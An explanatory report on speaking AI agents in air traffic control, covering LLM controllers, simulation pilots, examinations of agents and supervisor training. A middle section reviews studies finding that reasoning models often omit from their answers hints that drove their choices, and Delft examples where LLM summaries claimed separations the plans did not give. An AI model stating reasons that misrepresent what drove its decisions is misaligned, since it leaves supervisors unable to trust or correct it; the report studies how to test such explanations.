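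More people kept their trust in the agent when it gave reasons. Bogg counts this as a benefit, and cites a 2012 study by de Visser and colleagues in which people kept more of their trust after failures when automation seemed human. But if an agent is wrong half the time, its advice deserves less trust, even if the agent deserves credit for announcing the fault. Bogg's question about trust did not separate trust in the advice from credit for the announcement. The differences are also uncertain because the groups were so small and several people gave no clear answer.

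People also mostly left it to the agent to notice when something needed doing, whether or not it spoke, and giving reasons did not change this. In each trial, the agent made no recommendation about 14 drones, although acting on some of them could earn points. Participants acted on only 21% of these drones, and about half of those actions could earn nothing.

Bogg recommends letting the operator choose whether to hear reasons and keeping a written record of every message, including interrupted ones. Both suggestions fit his results. He also describes reasons as an "amplifier for recommendations", but operators took advice equally often with and without reasons, which gives little support for this. If he is right, a convincing false reason could do more harm than no reason.

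### Where the words come from

Bogg's agent chose its advice with a decision tree, so it could easily give a true reason by reporting the branch that led to the recommendation. Agents that don't use a decision tree have no such branch to report. How much a supervisor can believe a spoken account therefore depends on how the software produces it.

| Source of the words | Example | What could be false |
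|---|---|---|
| The command the agent sent | "BIGJET 347, descend flight level 170." | Little, if the software builds the sentence from the sent message. It gives no reason. |
| A template filled with the planner's own values | "170, above the traffic at 160." | A value may be wrong or out of date, or the traffic may not have decided the choice. |
| An explanation written by a language model | "I chose 170 to keep a safe margin without delaying the descent." | Any part of it, including whether the agent considered delay at all. |

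The first kind of account can be wrong if the software composes the sentence from the plan before sending the command, because a later fault could still change what the crew receives. Building the sentence from the message as sent avoids this, as does speaking to the crew by radio.

A template suits an agent like Hawk, because the rule that fired can fill the blank. For Falcon, which scores whole plans, the same template could mislead by naming the nearest aircraft as the reason. That aircraft would be at 160, but Falcon might have made the same choice without it.

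A language model can explain a complicated plan in ordinary words and answer questions about it. But it produces those words by predicting which should come next, and that process does not guarantee that they describe how the agent made its decision.

### Language models as controllers

*Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning*, by Andriuškevičius and Sun, describes language model agents built at Delft University of Technology to control simulated air traffic. In the simplest version, a single model requests data on the aircraft and their conflicts, sends a command to the simulator, and checks the result. In another version, a planner writes a plan in ordinary language, an executor turns it into commands, and a verifier watches the traffic and makes a new plan if a conflict remains.

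The researchers tested the agents on 120 conflicts between two, three or four aircraft that would otherwise have collided. They gave some agents a library of past conflicts, with notes on which commands had helped and why. The best version, a single agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o with the library, resolved 119 conflicts and let aircraft come too close in the remaining one. An agent using Llama 3 70B, a smaller model, resolved 62 conflicts without the library and 91 with it.

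These are good results for handling simulated conflicts, but they provide little evidence about the explanations. The researchers describe the explanations as human-level, yet they scored only whether the aircraft stayed apart. Their examples of failures show three ways an agent's words can be wrong.

An agent's explanation can contradict its own numbers. A Llama planner sent one aircraft to 15,500 feet and another to 16,000, then claimed that the 500 feet between them was "more than the required 2,000 ft". A supervisor would catch this at once because the planner gave the figures. If it had said only that the aircraft would have the required separation, she would have had to calculate the separation herself.

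**The agent does not always do what the plan says.** A GPT-4o planner called for two aircraft to maintain their heights and two others to change theirs, but the executor sent only the two commands to change height. The omission would be harmless if the first two aircraft were already level and stayed level, but if either was still climbing or descending, it could leave the height the plan depended on.

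**A summary sounds more certain than the plan justifies.** According to its summary, the same plan would keep all the conflicting aircraft at least 2,000 feet apart. But it put one at 26,200 feet and another at 25,000, only 1,200 feet apart, even though separating the two was a stated reason for the second aircraft's descent. Andriuškevičius and Sun discuss the missing commands but not this discrepancy, which shows how easily a reader can accept a confident summary.

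The library adds another risk, because the model wrote its notes after each command had worked, to explain why. Llama's notes were often inaccurate, so the researchers kept only those by GPT-4o. Even good notes could mislead Llama, which sometimes copied the solution to an old conflict into a new one where it didn't fit.

Changing the instructions fixed most of the failures when the researchers reran the unresolved conflicts. This is a weak test because they had designed the changes around those same failures. The GPT-4o version with three roles and the library still failed on two conflicts. In one, the planner gave an instruction without a number and the executor skipped it.

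Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, had nine language models play the controller in a transcript of a real light-aircraft flight around San Francisco Bay. The models answered the pilot's 36 transmissions in turn, and the researchers compared their replies with those of the real controllers. The test covered 540 conversations with different instructions and histories.

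The models reliably reproduced the form of controllers' speech but not its operational content. This weakens one of the main arguments for speech, that controllers can notice a bad command because it sounds wrong. A language model can give the wrong instruction in normal phrases, and its fluency may make the supervisor less suspicious.

The test also put the models at a disadvantage in some ways. They had the conversation and their instructions, but no radar picture. A reply could differ from the real controller's and still be acceptable, so the researchers added ratings by another language model, which they checked against a human expert. Newer models, or models with traffic data, might do better.

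Another design limits what the language model can do. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) describes systems in which a conventional solver generates possible solutions and the language model only filters or ranks them by the controller's expressed preferences. If the solver has already checked every option for safety, a bad ranking may waste time or fuel but should not put aircraft too close together. The model's explanation of its ranking could still be untrue.

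### Reasons a model leaves out

Checking numbers will not reveal a reason that is missing from the model's explanation. Researchers test for such omissions by adding a misleading hint to a question and seeing whether the explanation includes the model's use of it. The hint might be that a professor favours answer B, or that a leaked answer key gives B.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, analysed 12 openly available reasoning models, which write out a long passage of "thinking" before answering. The models answered 498 questions with six types of hint, and in 10,506 cases a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young searched the thinking and the answer separately for words connected with the hint.

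| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the thinking only | 55.4% |
| In both | 32.4% |
| In neither | 11.8% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |

A supervisor would normally hear something like the answer, since nobody could listen to thousands of words of thinking between clearances. On these figures, an explanation based on the answers alone would have omitted the hint in about two thirds of cases. A program that also read the thinking would have missed it in about one in eight.

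Models were most open about following a professor's hint, mentioning it in both their thinking and their answer 59% of the time. They were least open when the hint concerned consistency with an earlier answer, mentioning it only in their thinking in 72% of cases. An air traffic agent might similarly keep BIGJET 347 at flight level 210 to be consistent with its earlier advice, then tell the supervisor that the reason was traffic.

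The share of cases in which the hint appeared only in the thinking ranged from 20% for one model to 95% for another, so a result for one agent is weak evidence about another. A supervisor would need to test again whenever developers replaced the model.

The method is fairly crude. The word "source" or "pattern" can appear in a long passage of thinking without referring to the hint, and a model can admit to a hint in words that the search misses. Some models might also have chosen the wrong answer without any hint. Young notes that in his other work, classifying the responses differently changed the measured honesty of models' reasoning by up to 30 percentage points. The exact shares are therefore less certain than the finding that models often don't mention an influence in their answers.

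Other studies that Young cites had similar results. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (a different group from the army researchers) found that reasoning models disclosed some types of hint as little as 25% of the time. In 2026, Boppana and colleagues examined models' internal activity and found that models often settled on an answer early, then kept writing reasoning that no longer affected it. An agent that spoke such reasoning aloud would seem to be weighing options after it had already chosen one.

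Young proposes that the cause is training rather than deliberate deception. If developers reward a model only for correct final answers, nothing in the training encourages it to report what influenced those answers. This hypothesis suggests that asking an agent to explain itself will not be enough unless someone also tests the explanations.

### Checking statements against actions

None of these studies tested a complete method for checking a speaking air traffic agent, but their failures suggest what such a method should cover. For example, the statement "BIGJET 347 to 170, above the traffic at 160, level before the crossing" contains a command, a fact, a reason and a prediction, and each needs a different check.

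A program can check a command by comparing the spoken level with the message sent, the crew's readback and the height data the aircraft transmits. It should also compare the full plan with the full list of commands. In the Delft example, this would have shown that the plan had four instructions but the list had only two commands.

The program can check the stated fact by looking for an aircraft at 160 in the surveillance data and recalculating any stated separation. This would have caught both the 500-foot error and the 1,200-foot gap. The program should use its own data where possible, because an agent with a faulty speed calculation could give a reason that matched the agent's wrong figures.

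The supervisor can check the agent's prediction by watching whether BIGJET 347 is level before the tracks cross. The system can also record how often each type of prediction comes true, which gives her a better basis for trust than how the agent sounds. If predictions about levelling off are right 97 times in 100, but predictions about when crews will start down are right only 70 times in 100, she knows which type needs more attention.

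**The reason.** This is the hardest part to check, because the traffic at 160 may exist without having influenced the choice. Developers can copy the situation into a simulator, remove the crossing aircraft and let the agent choose again. A language model may choose differently from one run to the next, so they would need to repeat the test and compare:

*D* = *p*₁ − *p*₀

Here *p*₁ is the share of runs in which the agent chooses 170 with the crossing aircraft present, *p*₀ is the share without it, and *D* is the difference the aircraft makes. Suppose the agent chooses 170 in 19 of 20 runs with the aircraft and 3 of 20 without it. *D* is then 0.80, which supports the stated reason. If the agent instead chooses 170 in 18 of 20 runs without the aircraft, *D* is only 0.05, and something else probably explains the choice.

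*D* can be low even when the reason is true. If two aircraft were crossing at 160, removing one would leave the agent with the same reason to choose 170, so the developers would have to remove both. They could use the same method to look for influences the agent does not mention, for example by deleting its earlier statement that BIGJET 347 should stay at 210 and checking whether the agent's choice changes.

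A supervisor has no time to run such tests during a conflict. Developers can run them before the agent enters service and on recorded traffic afterwards. During live control, the software can check commands and facts before the voice speaks them, and limit spoken reasons to templates whose values it can verify. A language model's longer explanations could wait for later review, when someone has time to question them.

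When a check finds a false statement, the supervisor should correct the record that the agent reads as well as the aircraft's clearance, or the agent may keep building on its mistake. In the test by Ghazanfari and colleagues, one model began acknowledging everything the pilot said, and it answered only "Roger" when it should have ended the radar service and sent the pilot to Hayward's frequency. After the researchers replaced its earlier replies with the real controller's, it gave the right instruction and frequency at the same point in the flight.

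## Training agents and supervisors through speech

Ghazanfari and colleagues replaced a language model's earlier replies, which fixed one conversation but did not change the model. It could make the same mistake on the next flight. Lasting improvement takes training for both the agent and its supervisor. Trainee controllers already learn by talking to simulated aircraft, and similar exercises could test an agent that speaks its clearances or a supervisor who listens to them.

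### Software that plays the pilots

A controller's training depends on simulation pilots, who answer her radio calls and enter her instructions into the simulator. They are specialised staff, and a busy exercise may need several of them for one controller. Zuluaga-Gomez, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *A Virtual Simulation-Pilot Agent for Training of Air Traffic Controllers*, describe software that could take over the talking. In a complete system, one exchange would go like this:

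1. The trainee says "BIGJET three four seven, descend flight level one seven zero", and the software extracts the callsign, the command and the value.
2. The simulator starts the aircraft's descent and updates its position on the radar.
3. A response generator moves the callsign to the end and changes "descend" to "descending".
4. A synthetic voice reads back "Descending flight level one seven zero, BIGJET three four seven".

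The aircraft has to respond at a realistic speed, or the trainee will learn the wrong timing. Chew, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, describe a training simulator for the Singapore air force that calculates how fast an aircraft turns:

*r* = 1091 tan(*θ*) / *V*

Here *r* is the rate of turn in degrees per second, *θ* is the bank angle, and *V* is the airspeed in knots. An aircraft banked at 25 degrees and flying at 250 knots turns at about 2 degrees per second, so a 90-degree turn takes about 44 seconds. A trainee who gives the turn instruction too late will see the aircraft swing wide.

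The recogniser that Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues built had a word error rate of 5.5% on clean recordings of Vienna controllers. Their best result on noisy radio recordings was 15.9%. They report that the system identified callsigns with more than 96% accuracy, but only when the aircraft being addressed was specified in advance. Accuracy was 93.3% with a list of all nearby aircraft, which is what a simulator would have. Commands and values were harder to label than callsigns.

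Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues say that their system suits simple exchanges in the first phase of training, and that complex exercises still need people. They tested the system's parts separately and did not measure whether trainees learned from it.

An optional part of the software inserts wrong readbacks, such as "turning left" after the trainee has said "turn right", with a chosen probability. This is useful for more than saving staff, because real pilots made errors on fewer than 1% of clearances in the American recordings, and a trainee could wait hours to hear one. The software can produce ten in an afternoon and record which ones she caught.

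### CASPER

The FAA has used a similar program in its research simulators. *Computer-Automated Simulation Pilot (CASPER)* (Brown and Rein, 2024) describes two modes. In full-response mode, CASPER sends the command to the simulated aircraft and speaks the readback. In suggestion mode, it shows the command to a human simulation pilot, who accepts or changes it and answers the controller.

CASPER builds its expectations from standard phrases, the names of local waypoints and frequencies, and the aircraft in contact with the controller. It also checks whether a command makes sense for the aircraft's path.

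The FAA tested CASPER on more than 500 transmissions from an earlier simulation with human pilots. It produced the correct pilot command for 86% of them. Controllers had used standard phrases without mistakes or corrections in 85% of the transmissions, and CASPER's accuracy on these was 96%. Its accuracy on the rest was therefore only about 30%.

Brown and Rein point out that controllers tend to keep to standard phrases when they know they are talking to software. This habit helps beginners, who have to learn those phrases anyway. But they also need to learn to cope with pilots who hesitate, use odd wording or make unexpected requests, and a simulation that works only when everyone speaks correctly gives them little practice at this.

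In 2023, researchers used suggestion mode for eight weeks of data collection in a simulation of very busy northern California airspace. In earlier runs, at least five simulation pilots had struggled with the traffic, and some had operated hundreds of aircraft at once. People who had worked both with and without CASPER reported that it improved workload, accuracy and response time. The report gives no measurements of these improvements.

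In a smaller trial of full-response mode, two air traffic experts handled 30 minutes of arrivals into Denver while CASPER played the pilots and another program, AgentFly, played the controllers of neighbouring sectors. The experts said that CASPER answered accurately and promptly and that they felt immersed in the simulation. Brown and Rein suggest using CASPER in controller training, including practice through a web browser, but these are only proposals.

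### Two simulation pilots instead of four

Helmke, Shetty and colleagues' *Supporting Simulation Pilots by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* describes DLR software designed to help simulation pilots instead of replacing them. The software shows the controller's words and puts each command it recognises beside the right aircraft. The simulation pilot clicks to accept, reject or edit the command. The software recognised more than 75% of the commands that pilots would otherwise have entered by hand.

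DLR ran 107 simulations with two simulation pilots, whereas an earlier project with very heavy traffic had needed four for each controller. This comparison overstates how much the software helped, because in 51 of the runs controllers sent most clearances by data link and spoke only in special situations such as emergencies. The simulation pilots therefore had far less speech to handle in those runs. DLR had not yet run the same exercises without speech support.

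The recogniser came from a project on Vienna approach control, and DLR wanted to know whether it would work in a different airspace without retraining. It did not work well enough, mainly because it lacked local waypoint names such as "mobsa" and "ekern". In the 2023 runs, it recognised only 18% of instructions to fly directly to a waypoint. After DLR added more names, this rose to 41% in April 2024, but the share it got wrong also rose, from 8% to 19%. It produced no output for the remaining instructions.

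These simulation pilots did a supervisor's job on a small scale, because they had to check a machine's output against what they had heard. In April 2024, the software made 283 errors, including commands it missed. The pilots corrected 206 of them, or 73%, within the 30 to 60 seconds that the researchers allowed. About 4% of all commands remained wrong or missing.

Missing flight levels were the most serious problem. Pilots failed to enter a level in 23 cases, usually after the software had offered none, and entered a wrong level in only five. The software may have omitted levels more often than it got them wrong, so the counts don't prove that omissions are harder to notice. They are still a reason for caution when supervising an agent by listening, because the supervisor hears nothing when the agent omits a clearance.

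Helmke and colleagues argue that the uncorrected errors did not come from overtrust. In March 2024, a wrong audio setting made the software so unreliable that the pilots knew not to depend on it, yet they left 9% of commands uncorrected, compared with 4% in April. But the software failed far more often in March, so the pilots had more to correct. A better test would vary how reliable people believed the software to be while keeping its actual errors the same.

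### Local accents and automatic marks

Recent work has focused on adapting these systems to particular places. *Process Model for Integration of Speech Recognition and Understanding* (2025) describes a process of collecting local speech, adapting the software to local rules and names, and having people check its output. In a simulation of several remotely controlled airport towers, the process raised command recognition from 81% to 92%.

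Speech recognition for Singapore's air force needed more adaptation. One widely used recogniser had a word error rate of 107.8% on aviation speech with Singaporean accents. The rate can exceed 100% because words that the software adds also count as errors. Chew and colleagues trained a larger version on local and synthetic speech, and their paper gives its error rate as 23.45% in the text but 14.45% in the results table. Either figure is a large improvement, although the lower one still means about one error for every seven words.

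Synthetic voices are closer to being ready. In *Text-to-Speech Application for Training of Aviation Radio Telephony Communication Operators*, Ohneiser and Ahmed (2025) had 20 people, mostly controllers, rate voices made for radio training. Most voices copied from recordings of real speakers scored between 4 and 4.5 out of 5 overall on controllers' phrases, though raters noticed some problems with pauses and pronunciation. *Creating Artificial Voice Audio*, a DLR report, proposes using such voices for controllers' commands as well as simulation pilots' readbacks. An agent could use the same software to speak its clearances.

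ASTRA also marks the trainee's radio calls for accuracy, brevity and completeness. Fixed rules check the required phrases and numbers, and a language model judges differences in wording. The abstract reports scores of 91.7%, 88.2% and 86.9% for how closely the automatic marks matched reference marks. The scores don't measure how well trainees performed or whether the feedback helped them improve.

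Chew and colleagues write that ASTRA detects a safety violation when aircraft are either less than 500 feet apart vertically or less than 3 nautical miles apart horizontally. Controllers normally need only one kind of separation at a time. Taken literally, this rule would penalise a trainee for letting BIGJET 347 cross safely 1,000 feet above another aircraft. The software may apply the rule correctly, but an instructor should check before using its marks. ASTRA also doesn't assess planning or conflict resolution as skills in themselves, so a trainee could earn good marks for communicating a poor plan well.

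The same technology can also play the controller to train airline crews. The FAA's *Simulated Air Traffic Control Environment (SATCE)* describes trials with 26 Alaska Airlines pilots in February and April 2026 to find out whether simulated controllers make flight training more effective. Researchers have judged most automated simulation pilots by recognition rates and users' opinions, and have yet to find out whether these simulated pilots make controller training more effective.

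### Examining an agent like a trainee

Project Bluebird put its agents through exercises written for people. Carvell and colleagues call this Machine Basic Training. It is based on the five-month course that new NATS trainees take before more advanced training.

British regulations set out what an air traffic control course must teach, and a CAA document groups the requirements by type of control. NATS then lists how it will teach and assess each one. Carvell and colleagues decided which of the 39 objectives that NATS assesses through practical exercises an agent could attempt. They refined the selection in 15 workshops with controllers and instructors.

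Agents can practise on about 30 exercises of increasing difficulty. The examination exercises stay hidden, as they do for human trainees. Each agent controls traffic in three half-hour simulations while an instructor watches and writes a report. The instructor grades each skill as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A certified assessor then reads the three reports together and decides whether each skill is satisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark, because an isolated slip matters less than a repeated fault, but the agent must be satisfactory in every skill to pass.

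The assessors examined Hawk, which follows rules, and Falcon, which searches for efficient plans:

| Agent and date | Skills graded satisfactory | Skills graded unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

"Controlling" covers using headings, climbs and descents to move traffic through the sector. "Coordination" covers keeping agreements with neighbouring sectors, mainly by delivering each aircraft at the agreed level. Falcon did this perfectly because its designers required every plan to meet the agreed level.

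No agent passed, because none was satisfactory on safety. Falcon never let two aircraft come too close, but in several situations it did not ensure that they would stay apart if nobody gave another instruction. An assessor found that Hawk had failed in a similar way six times and given one unsafe clearance. An automatic score based only on minimum distances would have missed most of these faults.

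The method depends on instructors agreeing with one another. As a check, at least seven instructors independently marked each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Two standard measures of agreement were 0.59 and 0.64, where 1 means that all the instructors rank the runs in the same order. Carvell and colleagues call this strong agreement, though "moderate" might be fairer, since one instructor's report could still differ noticeably from another's. Instructors agreed as consistently about agents as about people, which supports using the same marking scheme for both.

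### What a spoken examination would add

Carvell and colleagues kept only one of ten communication criteria: handing aircraft over to the next sector in good time. They explain two of the nine exclusions. The simulator accepts only text commands with fixed wording, so it can't test standard phrases. It also lets an agent send several commands at once, so the agent never has to decide which aircraft to speak to first.

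This makes the exam easier for the agents than for human trainees, who must speak their instructions one at a time. If Hawk had to speak, a plan that earned a good grade in August might fail because the third aircraft received its instruction 20 seconds later.

A speaking agent and an automated simulation pilot would let instructors test most of what is missing:

| Skill that Machine Basic Training leaves out | A possible test |
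|---|---|
| Putting transmissions in the right order | Three aircraft need new headings, and one conflict is much more urgent than the others |
| Checking readbacks | BIGJET 347 reads back 160 after the agent has said 170 |
| Speaking clearly and concisely | A listener writes down the clearances without seeing the agent's text |
| Adjusting speech to the situation | A pilot twice asks the agent to repeat a long clearance |
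| Using standard phrases | An instructor marks the agent's calls against the radio manual |

Of these proposed tests, those of ordering and readbacks would reveal more than those of phrases, because the agent has to connect its words to the traffic. An agent that fills in standard sentences would easily do well on phrases, and even a language model that gives poor instructions can sound like a controller.

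The simulated pilots would need testing first. If BIGJET 347 descends to 160 after the agent said 170, the software that plays the pilot may be at fault. Examiners would need records of both the speech and the commands that entered the simulator, so that they did not mark the agent down for another program's mistake.

Researchers could also use the same runs to compare how many planned mistakes controllers catch when they hear the clearances and when they read them.

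### Correcting an agent in ordinary words

Hawk's improvement between January and August shows that ordinary language can train an agent that doesn't understand it. In the January examination, the assessor noted that three aircraft had missed their agreed exit levels and that Hawk did not always seem to consider "the bigger picture". Developers changed Hawk's rules so that it gave more weight to exit levels, found conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position in advance. In August, every aircraft reached its exit level and the assessor found the planning satisfactory.

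Some of Hawk's gain may be specific to the test. Carvell and colleagues describe one set of three examination exercises, so Hawk apparently faced the same ones twice. Its developers had also read detailed reports of what went wrong the first time. Testing Hawk on new exercises would show whether it had become a better controller in general.

This kind of correction is slow because a programmer has to turn each comment into a rule. With a language model, developers can change its written instructions instead. Ghazanfari and colleagues worked with a pilot to produce five versions of their instructions, each stricter than the last.

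Robotics researchers have looked for a way to do without the programmer. In *Yell At Your Robot* (2024), Shi and colleagues describe a robot controlled by two learned programs. One chooses a short instruction in words, such as "pick up the sponge", based on the scene. The other turns that instruction into movements. Because the two programs communicate in words, a person watching can interrupt with her own instruction, such as "move a bit to the left", and the robot follows it immediately.

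The correction also becomes training data. The system stores it with what the robot saw, and developers later use these records to retrain the program that chooses instructions. The next time the robot sees a similar scene, it should give itself the instruction that the person gave. Shi and colleagues found that this improved performance on long handling tasks without anyone guiding the robot's arms through new demonstrations. The method works only with movements the robot already knows.

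An air traffic agent could learn from its supervisor in the same way, by storing the traffic situation, the clearance it proposed and her correction. But a correction can support very different lessons:

| What the supervisor says | What the agent should learn |
|---|---|
| "BIGJET 347 to 170, not 160." | Choose 170 in this situation. The reason is unclear. |
| "Stay 1,000 feet above the crossing traffic." | Use the same rule at other crossings. |
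| "The crossing aircraft is going lower, so BIGJET 347 can continue to 110." | Nothing general. This depends on an agreement made today. |

If the agent treated the last correction as a rule, it might later send an aircraft down through traffic that was staying level. A robot that moves too far left can usually try again, but an air traffic agent should not try out a new lesson on real aircraft. Developers would have to retrain the agent offline and repeat its examination, including the exercises it had passed, in case the new lesson had damaged an old skill.

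A supervisor's silence is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that the clearance was good, that she did not notice it, or that correcting it was not worth the trouble. Suppose 50 of an agent's 1,000 clearances are wrong and its supervisor catches 73% of the errors, as DLR's simulation pilots did. If developers counted every uncorrected clearance as approved, about 14 wrong ones would enter the training data as good examples. These would tend to be the least noticeable errors, which the agent most needs to unlearn.

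If the speech recognition software transcribes a supervisor's "170" as "160", the agent gives a wrong clearance and then learns from the wrong number. Developers should keep the recording and have someone check each correction before using it for training.

### Training the supervisor

Most work on training controllers concerns people who direct traffic themselves. Supervising an agent takes additional skills, such as knowing what to do when the agent announces a fault. Bogg's participants had no training in this.

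The table lists four things a supervisor could practise. The exercises combine ideas from existing systems, but the projects behind those systems have not measured whether practice makes people better supervisors.

| Skill | Possible exercise | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the agent's limits | Replay situations in which instructors marked the agent down | Instructors can identify the weaknesses of an agent |
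| Catching errors | Listen for wrong levels, missing clearances and wrong readbacks | DLR's simulation pilots corrected 73% of the software's errors |
| Taking over | Accept a conflict from the agent after a short countdown | Experts have compared procedures for handing aircraft back |
| Controlling by hand | Run a busy sector without the agent | Bainbridge's argument that unused skills decay |

The instructors' reports on Hawk would be a good place for supervisors to start learning its limits. In January 2025, a supervisor would have needed to watch for aircraft missing their exit levels. By August, that advice was out of date, but she still had to check that Hawk's clearances would keep aircraft apart without further instructions. Supervisors would therefore need new training whenever developers changed the agent. Otherwise, someone who had learned to correct an old weakness might keep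 looking for it and overlook a new one.

Trainees should also practise catching errors that the agent doesn't announce. An instructor could have the agent give BIGJET 347 the wrong level, accept a wrong readback and then forget to turn another aircraft. The instructor would record whether the trainee noticed each problem, how long she took and whether her own clearance was safe. The instructor should also count the correct clearances she overruled, because a trainee who objected to everything would catch every error.

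A supervisor could pass a short test by luck. Suppose NATS required supervisors to catch 90% of inserted errors. In a test with ten errors, someone who normally catches only 70% would catch nine or more about 15% of the time. With 30 errors, she would reach 90% only about 1% of the time. But 30 errors in one afternoon would keep her far more alert than a reliable agent would, so instructors would need to spread the errors over many sessions and include some sessions with none.

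Takeover exercises could start with the agent explaining a conflict it can't solve and handing control of both aircraft back to the trainee. Later, the instructor could shorten the countdown to the handover, leave out the explanation or give a false one. The trainee would learn to check the traffic herself before relying on the agent's account.

Supervisors need time to practise their manual skills while the agent is idle. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift, or practise in a simulator if that is impractical. She also warned that a simulator can't reproduce unforeseen faults, so operators need general strategies as well as rehearsed responses. Automated simulation pilots would make this practice easier to arrange, because a supervisor could run a session alone at any time.

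Manual practice also takes up some of the staff time that the agent is meant to save. A supervisor who controlled traffic herself for 30 minutes of every eight-hour shift would spend about 6% of her working time on it. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to prepare her to take over when the agent fails. Researchers could find out by giving groups of supervisors different amounts of manual practice for several months, then making the agent fail without warning and comparing how well each group takes over.

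NATS has begun collecting data that could help show whether a simulator can identify people who will do well in training. NATS (2026) reports that it used BLADE, a platform based on Bluebird's simulation of British airspace, to assess candidates for controller training in autumn 2025. BLADE measures safety, efficiency and task completion, and lets recruiters assess skills such as situation awareness and communication. NATS expects to learn more about how well this works once the first candidates have finished college and started controlling traffic. Those results will be about people who control aircraft themselves, and the best controllers may not be the best at supervising an agent.
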